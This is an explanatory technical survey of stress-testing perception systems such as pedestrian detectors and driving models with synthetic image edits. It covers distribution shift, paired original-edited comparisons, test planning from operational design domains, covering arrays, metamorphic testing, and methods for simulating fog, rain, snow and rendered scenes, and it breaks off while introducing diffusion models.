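# Stress-testing perception systems with synthetic image edits

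## What a synthetic stress test of a perception system is

A perception system is software that turns camera or other sensor data into judgements such as "pedestrian" or "defective part". A synthetic stress test runs such a system on images deliberately altered in ways that may make it fail. Suppose a model judges whether a street photograph contains a pedestrian, and answers correctly on clear-day photographs. An engineer then uses an image editor to add snow to the road and air in one of those photographs, leaving the woman at the kerb where she was. The model now answers "no pedestrian", although the correct answer has not changed. If the edit worked as intended, the two images differ only in the snow.

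The example is invented, but similar effects have been measured. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that judges whether a pedestrian is about to cross, using an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full frames). In the driving simulator CARLA, the model's recall, the share of actual crossings it catches, fell from 0.926 in normal conditions to 0.751 in bad weather. Simulated raindrops caused bursts of spurious events that partly hid the pedestrian's motion, and fog lowered the contrast.

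Testers use synthetic images largely because real ones are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog photographs, contains 101 images. Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* that bad weather on building sites comes and goes, access is limited, and labelling the pictures takes a lot of work.

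### Models and the data that test them

The pedestrian model above is a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, usually with a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so its output shows where the road ends and the pavement begins. Factories often use an anomaly detector, which learns what good parts look like and flags parts that look different. It therefore needs few or no examples of defects.

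Developers fit all of these to training data and then score them on held-out test data, which are images not used in training. Both sets usually come from the same collection, with the same cameras, streets and months of the year. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, write the assumption behind this practice as an equation, training distribution equals test distribution, and add that it rarely holds once a model is in use. A good held-out score is reasonable evidence of how a system will perform on more data from the same collection. If the collection has no snow in it, the score gives almost no information about performance in snow, and collecting ten times as many test images from the same streets in the same summer would not help.

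Image classifiers that score almost the same on ordinary test images can differ much more on altered ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same standard classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random seed. On the ordinary test images, the 50 copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Small differences between the copies on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which would do better on the pixelated ones.

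Real weather also harms detection. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. One detector, YOLO11m, lost about 10% of its average precision for people in snow and 35% at night. Average precision accounts for both the people a detector misses and the boxes it draws where nobody is. Mahin and colleagues overstate their design when they present it as isolating the effect of the environment, because other things also changed between their training and test images.

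### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For an image x and its correct answer y, let p(x, y) be how often that pair occurs in training and q(x, y) how often it occurs in use. A shift occurs whenever q differs from p. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), the difference can be in any of these factors. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three kinds of shift that matter here.

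In covariate shift, the images change while the rule connecting image to answer stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. This is the shift that an image edit can imitate. A scenario-level edit changes something a person would name in the scene, such as the weather, the background, or the material of a surface. It alters x and is supposed to leave y unchanged.

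The imitation may be partial, however. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish snow, fog and darkness from semantic shift, where the objects themselves have unfamiliar attributes. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. An editor that adds snow to a summer photograph can easily leave the pedestrian in summer clothes. When Duong and colleagues instructed their editor to add snow, they asked for frost, a grey sky and snow on the ground but didn't mention clothing. A detector could pass that test and still miss people in winter clothes.

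Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often the classes occur, q(y) ≠ p(y), while each class looks the same as before, q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, pedestrians are common outside a school and rare on a motorway, but any one pedestrian looks much the same in both places. Adding snow to images does not simulate label shift. The tester can simulate it without an editor by drawing more or fewer existing photographs of each class. Inserting or deleting a pedestrian also changes the class frequencies, but it changes the correct answer for that image too, so the tester has to supply a new one.

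Real collections tend to mix changes in weather with other changes, so Mahin and colleagues' figures don't measure the effect of weather alone. By their counts, people make up about 9% of the labelled objects in the clear test images and about 29% in the night images. The clear images also come from one dataset (BDD100K) and all the bad-weather images from another (ACDC). Darkness, the different collection and the different mix of objects all contributed to the 35% loss at night, in unknown proportions.

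Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of news articles, where the line between local and world news depends on where the newspaper is. An industrial example would be a customer tightening a tolerance, so that a scratch acceptable on Monday is a defect on Tuesday. Editing the images cannot reproduce this change, because the pixels are identical on both days. Someone has to relabel the images instead. An edit can still change the right answer by accident. For example, if added fog completely hides a pedestrian, it is no longer reasonable to expect the system to answer "pedestrian". An edit is label-preserving if the original answer is still correct afterward.

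### Notation and the paired comparison

Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, and let T(x, s) be the image after a synthetic edit T with severity s, for example the density of added fog. At s = 0, the edited image is x itself. The basic operation of a synthetic stress test is to compare f(x) with f(T(x, s)). The images x and T(x, s) form an original–edited pair. For a classifier and an edit that preserves the label y, a failure like the one in the opening example is a pair with f(x) = y and f(T(x, s)) ≠ y.

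D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such images. A tester can average over the whole edited set, which yields the accuracy drop:

drop(s) = accuracy of f on the images x − accuracy of f on the images T(x, s)

If a classifier is right on 940 of 1,000 original images and on 780 of the same images with snow added, its accuracy drops by 16 percentage points. The tester can also compare the classifier's two answers for each image. The drop in accuracy understates how many right answers became wrong, because an edit usually also turns a few wrong answers into right ones.

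Pairing removes most of the ambiguity in comparisons between separate image collections. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) re-rendered city scenes from a game engine with the same camera and drone flight path, but added rain, fog or snow at a chosen strength between 0 and 1. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points, averaged over several detectors, while false alarms hardly changed. The extra misses can be attributed to the snow more confidently than if the snowy images had come from a separate collection of photographs.

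Even this comparison contains a confounding change, which is an unintended difference between the images. Snow falls only in their winter scenes, where the trees are bare, while the clear-weather counterparts come from an older dataset that covers spring and summer, so the background behind a small drone also differs. Image editors introduce other confounding changes. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, warn that editors of the type they used can wash out fine detail. A detector that misses a blurred pedestrian in an image edited to look like night may therefore have failed because of the lost detail rather than the darkness. A control edit, which runs the image through the same tool without requesting the change, gives an estimate of the harm the tool does by itself.

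The methods used to implement T have changed considerably over the years. The benchmark ImageNet-C, from 2019, applied pixelation, noise and a simple simulated snow to standard test photographs at graded intensities. Around the same time, researchers were simulating weather with some physics in it. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) treats Foggy Cityscapes, which thickens fog with distance from the camera, as the early landmark. Game engines and simulators such as CARLA allowed testers to rebuild the whole scene under new conditions, but they had to start from a rendered world instead of a photograph. Neural networks then learned to turn day into night from unmatched examples of each, and current tools edit a photograph according to a written instruction. Ruck and colleagues had three vision-language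 models judge fog, rain, snow and night added to 40 clear-day driving photographs. The models accepted the best generative editor's images about 3.6 times as often as those of the best rule-based method. *SparseWAM* (2026), a study of driving models, uses an editor of this newer type to produce 400 pairs for each of four changes: night, rain, an added pedestrian and a removed lead vehicle.

### Three claims a test might support

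People use these tests to support one of three claims, and a set of edited images that is good enough for one claim may be useless for another.

The least demanding claim is that a failure exists. One pair of original and edited images is enough to support it, provided that the original answer still holds for the edited image, that the edited image resembles something the camera could really deliver, and that the named change caused the error. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) made claims of this kind. Its method inserts an object into a real photograph and checks whether the detector's other findings stay consistent, and it exposed tens of thousands of errors in commercial detection services. Such a result gives engineers specific images to examine but does not show how often the failure will occur on the road. Finding no errors in ten thousand pairs also does not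 establish that the model never fails in snow.

It is harder to show that model A is more robust than model B, because the tester needs a whole set of pairs and the editor's flaws must not favour one of the models. Hashemi and colleagues compared two classifiers that decide whether a wildlife-camera image contains an animal, one trained on day images only and the other on day and night images. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed animals and false alarms. On real day images the day-only model scored slightly higher, 0.711 to 0.694. On the same images edited to look like night, it scored 0.100 and the other model scored 0.452. The original test set, with 864 day images and only 100 night images, favoured the day-only model by about 0.01. When edited night images were added to the day images in a realistic proportion, the model trained on both scored higher,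 0.642 to 0.591, and real night images gave the same order. Only one of these models had trained on night images, so they were easier to rank than two models with similar training would be.

Ranking systems by robustness also requires a definition of "more robust." Averaged over their four conditions, Mahin and colleagues' Faster R-CNN detector kept 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%. Yet YOLO11m still scored higher in bad weather, 0.51 against 0.45, because it started with a higher score. The better choice therefore depends on whether a buyer wants the detector that finds more in bad weather or the one that loses the smallest share of its score. Even then, a comparison between one trained copy of each design may not show which design is better in general, because the difference may be partly due to the random seed, as the 50 near-identical classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues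 suggest.

The hardest claim to support is a forecast that accuracy in the field will fall by a given amount. If an image editor exaggerates the harm of snow by a third for every model, the ranking by accuracy drop is still correct, but every forecast is wrong. A forecast also requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which edited images don't show. If w(s) is the share of operating time spent at severity s, and drop(s) is the loss of accuracy at that severity, the expected fall is the sum of w(s) × drop(s) over all severities. Suppose light snow takes up 4% of the year and lowers accuracy by 5 points, and heavy snow takes up 1% and lowers it by 30. The fall over the year is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points, which looks harmless even though nobody should use the system in heavy snow.

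The estimated drop in performance is also uncertain. For the day-only wildlife classifier, F1 fell by 0.61 on the edited images and by about 0.64 on real night images. But the editor had learned from real night images in the same collection, so a team with no night photographs could not have built it. In *t-RAIN* (2023), snow was the easiest weather for pedestrian detectors in real images but the hardest in synthetic ones, possibly because the image generator's privacy safeguards had made the people look odd.

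## Choosing which conditions to change and what answer to expect

For a driving system, the list of conditions worth editing into images can start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system should work. *Road Vehicles* (2023), published as ISO 34503, gives a common structure for writing an ODD. It has three top-level groups, each divided into finer attributes. Scenery elements stay in one place, like roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, illumination, and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements move, and they include the vehicle itself.

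To turn this tree into a test plan, an engineer picks the attributes that change how a scene looks and gives each a few levels, which makes it a factor. The engineer leaves out data connections because a camera cannot see them. Continuous factors such as rainfall must first be divided into levels (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2022). *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification with almost the same structure as the ISO taxonomy, gives usable boundaries for several of them, and most of the levels below follow it. The camera positions are invented because neither taxonomy has a heading for them, though ISO lets users add their own attributes.

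| Factor | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none; light (under 2.5 mm per hour); moderate (2.5–7.6); heavy (7.6–50); violent (50–100); cloudburst (over 100) |
| Snowfall | none; light (visibility over 1 km); moderate (0.5–1 km); heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Lighting | day (over 2,000 lux); low light; night (under 1 lux) |
| Road surface material | asphalt; concrete slabs; cobblestones; gravel |
| Road surface condition | dry; wet; standing water; icy; snow-covered |
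| Background | buildings; vegetation; street furniture; roadworks |
| Camera position | car height; van height; car height, tilted 3° down |

ISO treats all attributes as equally important, so it doesn't help decide which to test first. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a lane-detector study that picked out the key factors using the analytic hierarchy process, which ranks factors by comparing them two at a time. ISO does specify testing each attribute at values inside the ODD, across its boundary, and outside it. If a system's ODD permits only light rain, the plan should include rain just above 2.5 mm per hour, where the system should detect that it has left its ODD.

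A script can do some of this work once software can read the ODD. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote the ISO taxonomy as templates with permitted values. In their example, a lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the software rejects anything else. But an image editor that works from written instructions has no setting for rainfall in millimetres per hour, and the "heavy rain" it produces could match any of several rain levels in the table. A test record should therefore state whether a level is a measured quantity or a phrase typed into an editor.

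### Too many combinations

Khastgir advises developers to consider weather attributes together, for example heavy rain with a strong breeze. Combining conditions quickly increases the number of images. A plan with 6 kinds of weather, 4 lighting levels, 5 road surfaces and 8 materials for an object lying in the road would have 6 × 4 × 5 × 8 = 960 combinations. Editing 200 photographs into each of them would produce 192,000 images, all of which need checking, even before varying the background or the camera.

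The usual compromise is pairwise testing, in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. The plan above contains 194 such pairs. Weather and material alone account for 6 × 8 = 48 of them, and each test covers only one of those 48, so covering every pair takes at least 48 tests. Here, 48 are also enough. If the weathers are numbered w from 0 to 5 and the materials m from 0 to 7, one sufficient plan runs each weather with each material once, using road surface (w + m) mod 5 and lighting level (m + 3w) mod 4, where mod means the remainder after division. These 48 tests also cover all the other pairs.

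Such a list is called a covering array. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends covering arrays for object detectors because a detector may be sensitive to particular combinations of properties. Some combinations make no sense, such as heavy snowfall on a dry road. The engineer has to rearrange the tests that contain them, because deleting a test also deletes the sensible pairs in it.

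Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. A detector might find a black plastic crate under any two of night, rain and wet cobbles, but miss it when all three occur together. The example plan contains 712 combinations of three levels. Each test includes four of them, so 48 tests cover at most 192, or 27%. Covering them all would take at least 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 tests.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure requires. Two papers give relevant figures, though none come from neural networks. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* cites studies of ordinary software in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports lower rates for train-control software, where tests covering every pair of inputs caught 52% of deliberately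 inserted faults on average, and tests covering every combination of four caught only 60%.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence for neural networks, using models that answer questions about pictures. It combined five kinds of image damage, such as blur, with five kinds of surface error in the question, such as typing mistakes, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations for each picture and question. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under every change applied alone, 26–29% failed under at least one combination, even though fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Within 25 tests per question, pairwise lists found 53–57% of these vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest settings found 65–68%, and an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80%.

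Those percentages probably won't carry over to snow or new materials, since they come from changes to pixels and spelling. The order of the three methods is more likely to hold, because a pairwise list spreads its tests evenly whether or not a condition does any harm. A team that has results from earlier models should use some of its tests on the combinations where those models failed. It will also need some edits that change one factor at a time, because an image from a pairwise list may differ from the original in all four factors, and the team then can't tell which one caused an error.

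### Stating the answer in advance

Without an expected answer, nobody can call the model's output on an edited image a failure. Labelling every edited image by hand would use up much of the saving from making them synthetically. Metamorphic testing gets round this by stating how the outputs before and after a known change should relate. For a classifier and added snow, the relation might be f(T(x, s)) = f(x). For a model whose output is a number, such as a steering angle, exact equality is too strict, so the tester allows a margin ε:

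|f(T(x, s)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

The tester doesn't need to know the correct angle, but a model that makes the same mistake on both images passes. The tester also has to judge how wide to make the margin, since a narrow one counts harmless variations as failures and a wide one misses real errors.

*DeepTest* (2017) was one of two early systems that applied the method to driving networks that turn a road image into a steering angle. It altered road images with transformations such as blur, rotation and simple rain. There were too many combinations of transformations to try, so it used a greedy search. The search applied two transformations to an image, kept the result if it activated units of the network that earlier tests had left inactive, and then built on the images it had kept. This increased neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that a test set activates. However, Wan and Wang cite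 later work in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects.

DeepRoad, from 2018, replaced the hand-written transformations with a generative network. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes how the network mapped dry and snowy road scenes into one shared internal code, so it could encode a dry scene and decode it as a snowy one. The resulting images exposed thousands of inconsistent outputs in well-known driving models. An inconsistent output is a good sign of an error only if snow should not change the output, which is roughly true of the steering angle on a given bend but not of the speed.

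### When the answer should change

Adding rain to a photograph of a road should not change the label "stop sign", but it may lower the safe speed. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it. A system that still allows that vehicle 70 km/h after the edit has failed, but a test that counts only changed outputs as failures would pass it. The tester therefore has to write down how each edit should affect each output, if at all.

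A tester can start from a written requirement. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements with a condition and a consequence. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate. Anything the condition does not mention, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, should make no difference. The method arranges these irrelevant features in a tree and tests from the top down. In the driving example, the first edits replaced the whole vehicle ahead, and later ones changed only its colour or only its type. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to failures, and among vehicle types, trucks appeared in the most failing images. Testing from the top also saves effort, because the tester can drop or postpone branches that cause few failures. The tester must check that the condition still holds after each edit, because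 a truck drawn in place of a small car may look closer or further away, and the requirement applies only within 10 metres.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested whether weather changes the driving decisions of six open vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They made fog, rain and snow versions of 24 clear daytime scenes, 72 edited images in total, using physics-based models for the fog and rain and the image generator Stable Diffusion for the snow. The vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. On average, they changed their answer in 29.2% of the original–edited pairs, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream 2B to 39.3% for PaliGemma 3B. Rain changed 33.0% of answers, fog 32.5% and snow 26.4%.

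Gangisetty and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign that the models make too little use of the image. This is convincing for Moondream, which was right on only 36.6% of questions about clear scenes, largely because it answers yes too often. If a model already answers yes to a question about headlights in sunshine, its answer can't change to yes when fog appears. But the share of changed answers is hard to interpret as a general score, because it doesn't show whether an answer should have changed. Suppose rain should change the answers to 30 questions out of 100. A model that changes those 30 answers scores 30%, and so does a model that changes 30 of the other 70. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but on the study's unedited weather images it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, which changed 32.6% of its answers. A better test would report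 both how often a model changes answers that should change and how often it keeps answers that should stay the same.

The counterfactual test in *SparseWAM* does sort its four sets of 400 pairs by whether the edit should matter. Its developers edited daytime frames, and classed removing the vehicle ahead and inserting a pedestrian on an open road as relevant to planning. They classed conversion to night and to rain as background changes. The test then measures how far an edit moves the encoder's output z, the list of numbers into which the model compresses an image:

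S = ‖z(edited) − z(original)‖ / ‖z(original)‖

For the SparseWAM encoder, S averaged 0.736 for the planning edits and 0.520 for the background edits, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 0.43 for the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2, 0.34 for the video-trained V-JEPA 2.1, and 0.19 for the encoder of a video generator. Some of this gap is expected, because nightfall changes every pixel while a pedestrian changes a small patch, and because only the SparseWAM encoder was trained on planning.

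The ratio describes the encoder, so a large movement in z does not guarantee that the car brakes. Treating rain as background is also questionable. Under ISO's example rule, the car must slow down in rain, and a planner could not do that if its encoder had discarded information about the rain. A high ratio is desirable only for decisions that should not depend on the weather.

An unchanged decision can also have a cause outside the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited traffic lights and stop signs while keeping a planner's recent motion and route instruction fixed. In a separate analysis of the planner's internal features, the image alone explained 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. A planner like this may drive through an edited red light because its recent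 speed, which the edit did not change, still suggests that the road is clear.

### New materials and hidden objects

Material edits need particular care because changing an object's material can change what the object is. A pedestrian re-rendered in bronze is a statue, so a detector is right to stop reporting a person. Other edits change only an object's attributes. The roadside dataset in *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) has more than 100,000 labelled objects in ten categories, with attributes that include material and physical condition. If an edit turns a steel bollard into a plastic one, the object is still a bollard, but its material label should change. The scene classifier in *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has separate classes for dry, wet and snowy roads, so its answer should always change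 when an edit covers the road with snow. In factory inspection, a new surface texture may itself be a defect, so the tester has to agree on the expected answer with whoever sets the quality limits.

An edit can also be so strong that no observer could answer. A rough calculation shows where this begins for fog. Khastgir describes fog by its meteorological optical range, the distance over which it reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the range is V metres, light from an object d metres away keeps a fraction 0.05^(d/V) of its strength. With V = 50, that is 22% at 25 metres, 5% at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. The same fog may therefore leave a near pedestrian recognisable and hide a distant one, so the tester has to decide for each object whether the original label still applies. A simple check is to show people the edited image without the original and ask what they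 see. Software can partly automate this check.

If human reviewers cannot find the pedestrian in the edited image, counting the model's miss as an error inflates the accuracy drop. But on a real road the pedestrian would still be there, so the tester should keep the image for a test of the whole vehicle. ISO calls for a driving system to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and respond, for instance by handing control to a ready driver or bringing the car to a safe stop. The expected answer in that test is the handover or the stop.

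## Making the edited images

Methods for making edited images differ mainly in the input they need. A rule-based filter needs only the photograph. A physical model of fog also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A renderer needs a complete 3D scene, and a generative editor needs an instruction and a network already trained on a very large number of images. The input largely determines which features of the edited image a tester can set exactly.

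### Rule-based filters

A rule-based filter computes new pixel values from the old ones by a fixed formula, usually with some random numbers mixed in. The best-known set of images made this way is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each, producing 75 altered versions of every photograph.

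The corruptions come in four groups. The noise group imitates poor light, the random arrival of photons, and bit errors. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, and a camera rushing towards an object. The digital group changes the contrast, stretches small regions, pixelates the image, or compresses the file. The weather group adds snow, frost, or fog, or changes the brightness, and is the only group that comes close to scenario-level edits.

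The fog filter generates a cloudy texture, different for every image, and blends it into the photograph. It makes the texture with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with random values at the corners of a square, sets the points in between to the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this in ever smaller squares with ever smaller offsets. The filter has no information about distance, so it veils a car 10 metres away about as heavily as one 200 metres away. A detector's score on this fog therefore gives little indication of the distance at which it would lose a car in real fog. Similarly, the snow filter has no information about which surfaces face upwards, so it cannot put snow on the road and leave the walls bare.

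However, filters are easy to apply and repeatable. The machine-learning library TensorFlow includes a ready-made version of the set with fixed random numbers, so two teams that generate it get the same images. Most filters also leave every object where it was, which keeps bounding boxes and segmentation labels valid. The stretching filter is an exception because it moves the outlines of objects. A stretched image of a frog can still be labeled "frog", but a segmentation test would need a new label.

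The five severity levels have no physical units, and the same level is not equally hard across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does, so level 3 fog and level 3 brightness are not equally hard. The images are also saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds some compression damage to every image and is a small confound. A tester can control for this by saving the unedited photographs with the same JPEG compression.

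### Fog from a physical model

Fog affects light on its way to a camera in two ways. It removes part of the light coming from an object, and it scatters daylight into the line of sight, which adds a pale veil. The standard model has one term for each effect:

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

For each pixel, R is the brightness in clear air, L is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance from the camera in metres, and β is the density of the fog per metre. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and I is the brightness in the edited image.

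If β is 0.03 per metre, the visibility is about 100 metres (2.996/β, since t is 0.05 at the meteorological optical range). For a car 50 metres away, t = exp(−0.03 × 50) ≈ 0.22. If the car's tyres have a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its white doors 0.7 and the fog 0.8, then in the edited image the tyres have a brightness of 0.64 and the doors 0.78. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.13, so the car keeps about 22% of its contrast. At 200 metres, the remaining contrast is less than one step in an image with 256 brightness levels, so no detector could find the car from the pixels.

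Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used this equation to build Foggy Cityscapes, described in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). They started from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, and made five versions with β between 0.005 and 0.06, which gives visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50. Adding fog doesn't move anything in the scene, so each foggy image could use the same labels as the clear original.

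Most of the work went into estimating distances. Cityscapes has only depth estimates made by matching the left and right pictures from a stereo camera, and these contain large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each photograph into roughly 2,000 small patches of similar colour. Where at least 60% of a patch had usable depth values, they fitted a plane to those values. Patches with too few values got the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. They then converted depth into distance along the line of sight, computed t for each pixel, and smoothed t without blurring it across the edges in the photograph.

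This care seems to matter, although the evidence is weak. On the 101 real fog photographs in Foggy Driving, a segmentation model fine-tuned on their fog reached a mean overlap with the true regions of 37.8%, compared with 36.2% after fine-tuning on a cruder fog that filled each hole from the nearest valid pixel, and 34.9% with no fog training. With so few photographs, the 1.6-point difference between the two fogs could easily be chance.

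Errors in distance are most visible at the edges of objects, where fog meant for the background can spill onto a pedestrian or leave a clear halo around one. A detector might respond to the halo. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduces the problem in a second version of the dataset, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, which uses the labelled outlines of objects to keep fog from crossing them. The method works only on photographs that already have these labels.

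The equation also limits which photographs are suitable. It assumes one fog brightness L for the whole scene, which is reasonable by day but not at night, when headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. Sunny photographs also work poorly, because their sharp shadows and high contrast remain visible through the added fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected images with an overcast sky in which the software had taken L from a pixel that was actually sky. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled photographs met both conditions. If a team adds fog to all of its clear-day images, many of them will probably look wrong.

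### Why rain and snow are harder

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) points out that fog is steady and that its effect on a pixel depends only on distance. Rain and snow change the air, the lens and every exposed surface, and each of these three effects needs its own model.

A falling drop moves while the shutter is open, so it appears as a streak. The streak's length depends on the exposure time and the drop's distance. Its brightness depends on the surrounding scene, because a drop bends light from a wide area into the camera. *Physics-Based Rendering* simulates the falling drops for a chosen rainfall, such as 100 mm per hour. It draws the larger ones as streaks and renders the rest as a fog-like loss of contrast. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) adds physically simulated rain to three driving datasets and compares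 this method with a learned translation of the whole image and with a combination of the two.

This gives severity a unit, which the rain levels of an operational design domain also use. But a single rainfall figure does not fully describe the rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines artificial rain on proving grounds and argues that a reading at one fixed point cannot describe what a moving sensor meets, since both the intensity and the make-up of the rain vary along its path. The same objection applies to an edited image with "50 mm per hour" in its file name, because fine drizzle and large drops can add up to the same rainfall and look quite different.

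Drops on the lens are easier to draw because they are in front of everything else, so they need no distance map. In video, though, they have to persist from frame to frame. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, treats each drop or flake as a particle with a position, a size and a velocity, and updates all three with some randomness at every frame, so a drop slides down the picture over several seconds instead of flickering.

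Wet roads need much more information. Water darkens asphalt and turns it into a partial mirror, so the software has to work out which pixels show road, which way the surface tilts and what it would reflect. *muSync-GS* (2026) does this in a 3D reconstruction of a filmed drive, using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It has explicit settings for the depth of the water film, the depth of the snow and the share of the road that snow covers. The same settings determine tyre grip, so a road that looks icy does not behave like a dry one in simulation.

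Even a good reconstruction may not show where puddles would form. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) notes that dips of a few millimetres in the road are invisible in ordinary driving video, so it places puddles using random patterns fixed to positions on the road. The puddles can look plausible and stay put as the car drives past, but they will not be where that road floods.

Snow edits need both falling flakes and accumulated snow. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds haze to the background with the same kind of scattering model used for fog, then lays flakes over it, but it adds no snow to the ground. AutoWeather4D makes its flakes move through the scene, with 6,000 particles falling at 2 metres per second in a light wind. For accumulation, *Weather-Magician* (2025) places white blobs on the reconstructed surfaces, fills the gaps between them along locally flat planes and removes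 stray ones. It also makes the snow more opaque to stop the road showing through, which sometimes makes snow behind an object appear in the wrong place. If the object is a pedestrian, a perception system could miss them because of this rendering error rather than the simulated weather.

### Rendering the whole scene

A rendered scene is described in a file that lists the shapes, materials, lamps and camera, so nothing has to be estimated from a photograph. The software uses this file to calculate how much light reaches each pixel. A material is mostly a set of numbers for colour, roughness and how metallic it is. To turn a cardboard box into a polished steel one, the tester changes those numbers and renders the scene again, and the highlights and reflections change to match. The tester can change the position of the sun or the height of the camera just as easily.

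The labels are exact because the renderer records which object produced each pixel and how far away it is. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses these distances in the fog equation above to add fog to fully rendered street scenes, which avoids the artefacts around objects in Foggy Cityscapes. The paper reports that the result looks far more realistic, though this is a comparison by eye between different scenes.

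Effects that depend on motion are also easier to produce in a simulator, which already contains the speed and position of every vehicle. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) uses a physical model to generate the spray from vehicles as particles in real time. Spray causes many false returns in lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An image editor would leave the lidar data unchanged, so a system that combines camera and lidar would receive spray in the image but not in the lidar scan.

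Rendered images tend to look artificial. Surfaces are often too clean, objects repeat, and the noise of a real camera is missing or simplified. A detector trained on photographs may therefore do worse on a rendered scene even in clear weather. Rendering both images of an original–edited pair removes this difference from the comparison, but snow may still affect the detector differently in a rendered scene than on a real street. Most of the work and expense comes at the start, when somebody has to build or buy the scene. Rendering it under another thousand lighting conditions then takes only computing time.

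### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current generative editors use a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise in small steps. Its training starts with ordinary images. The software takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

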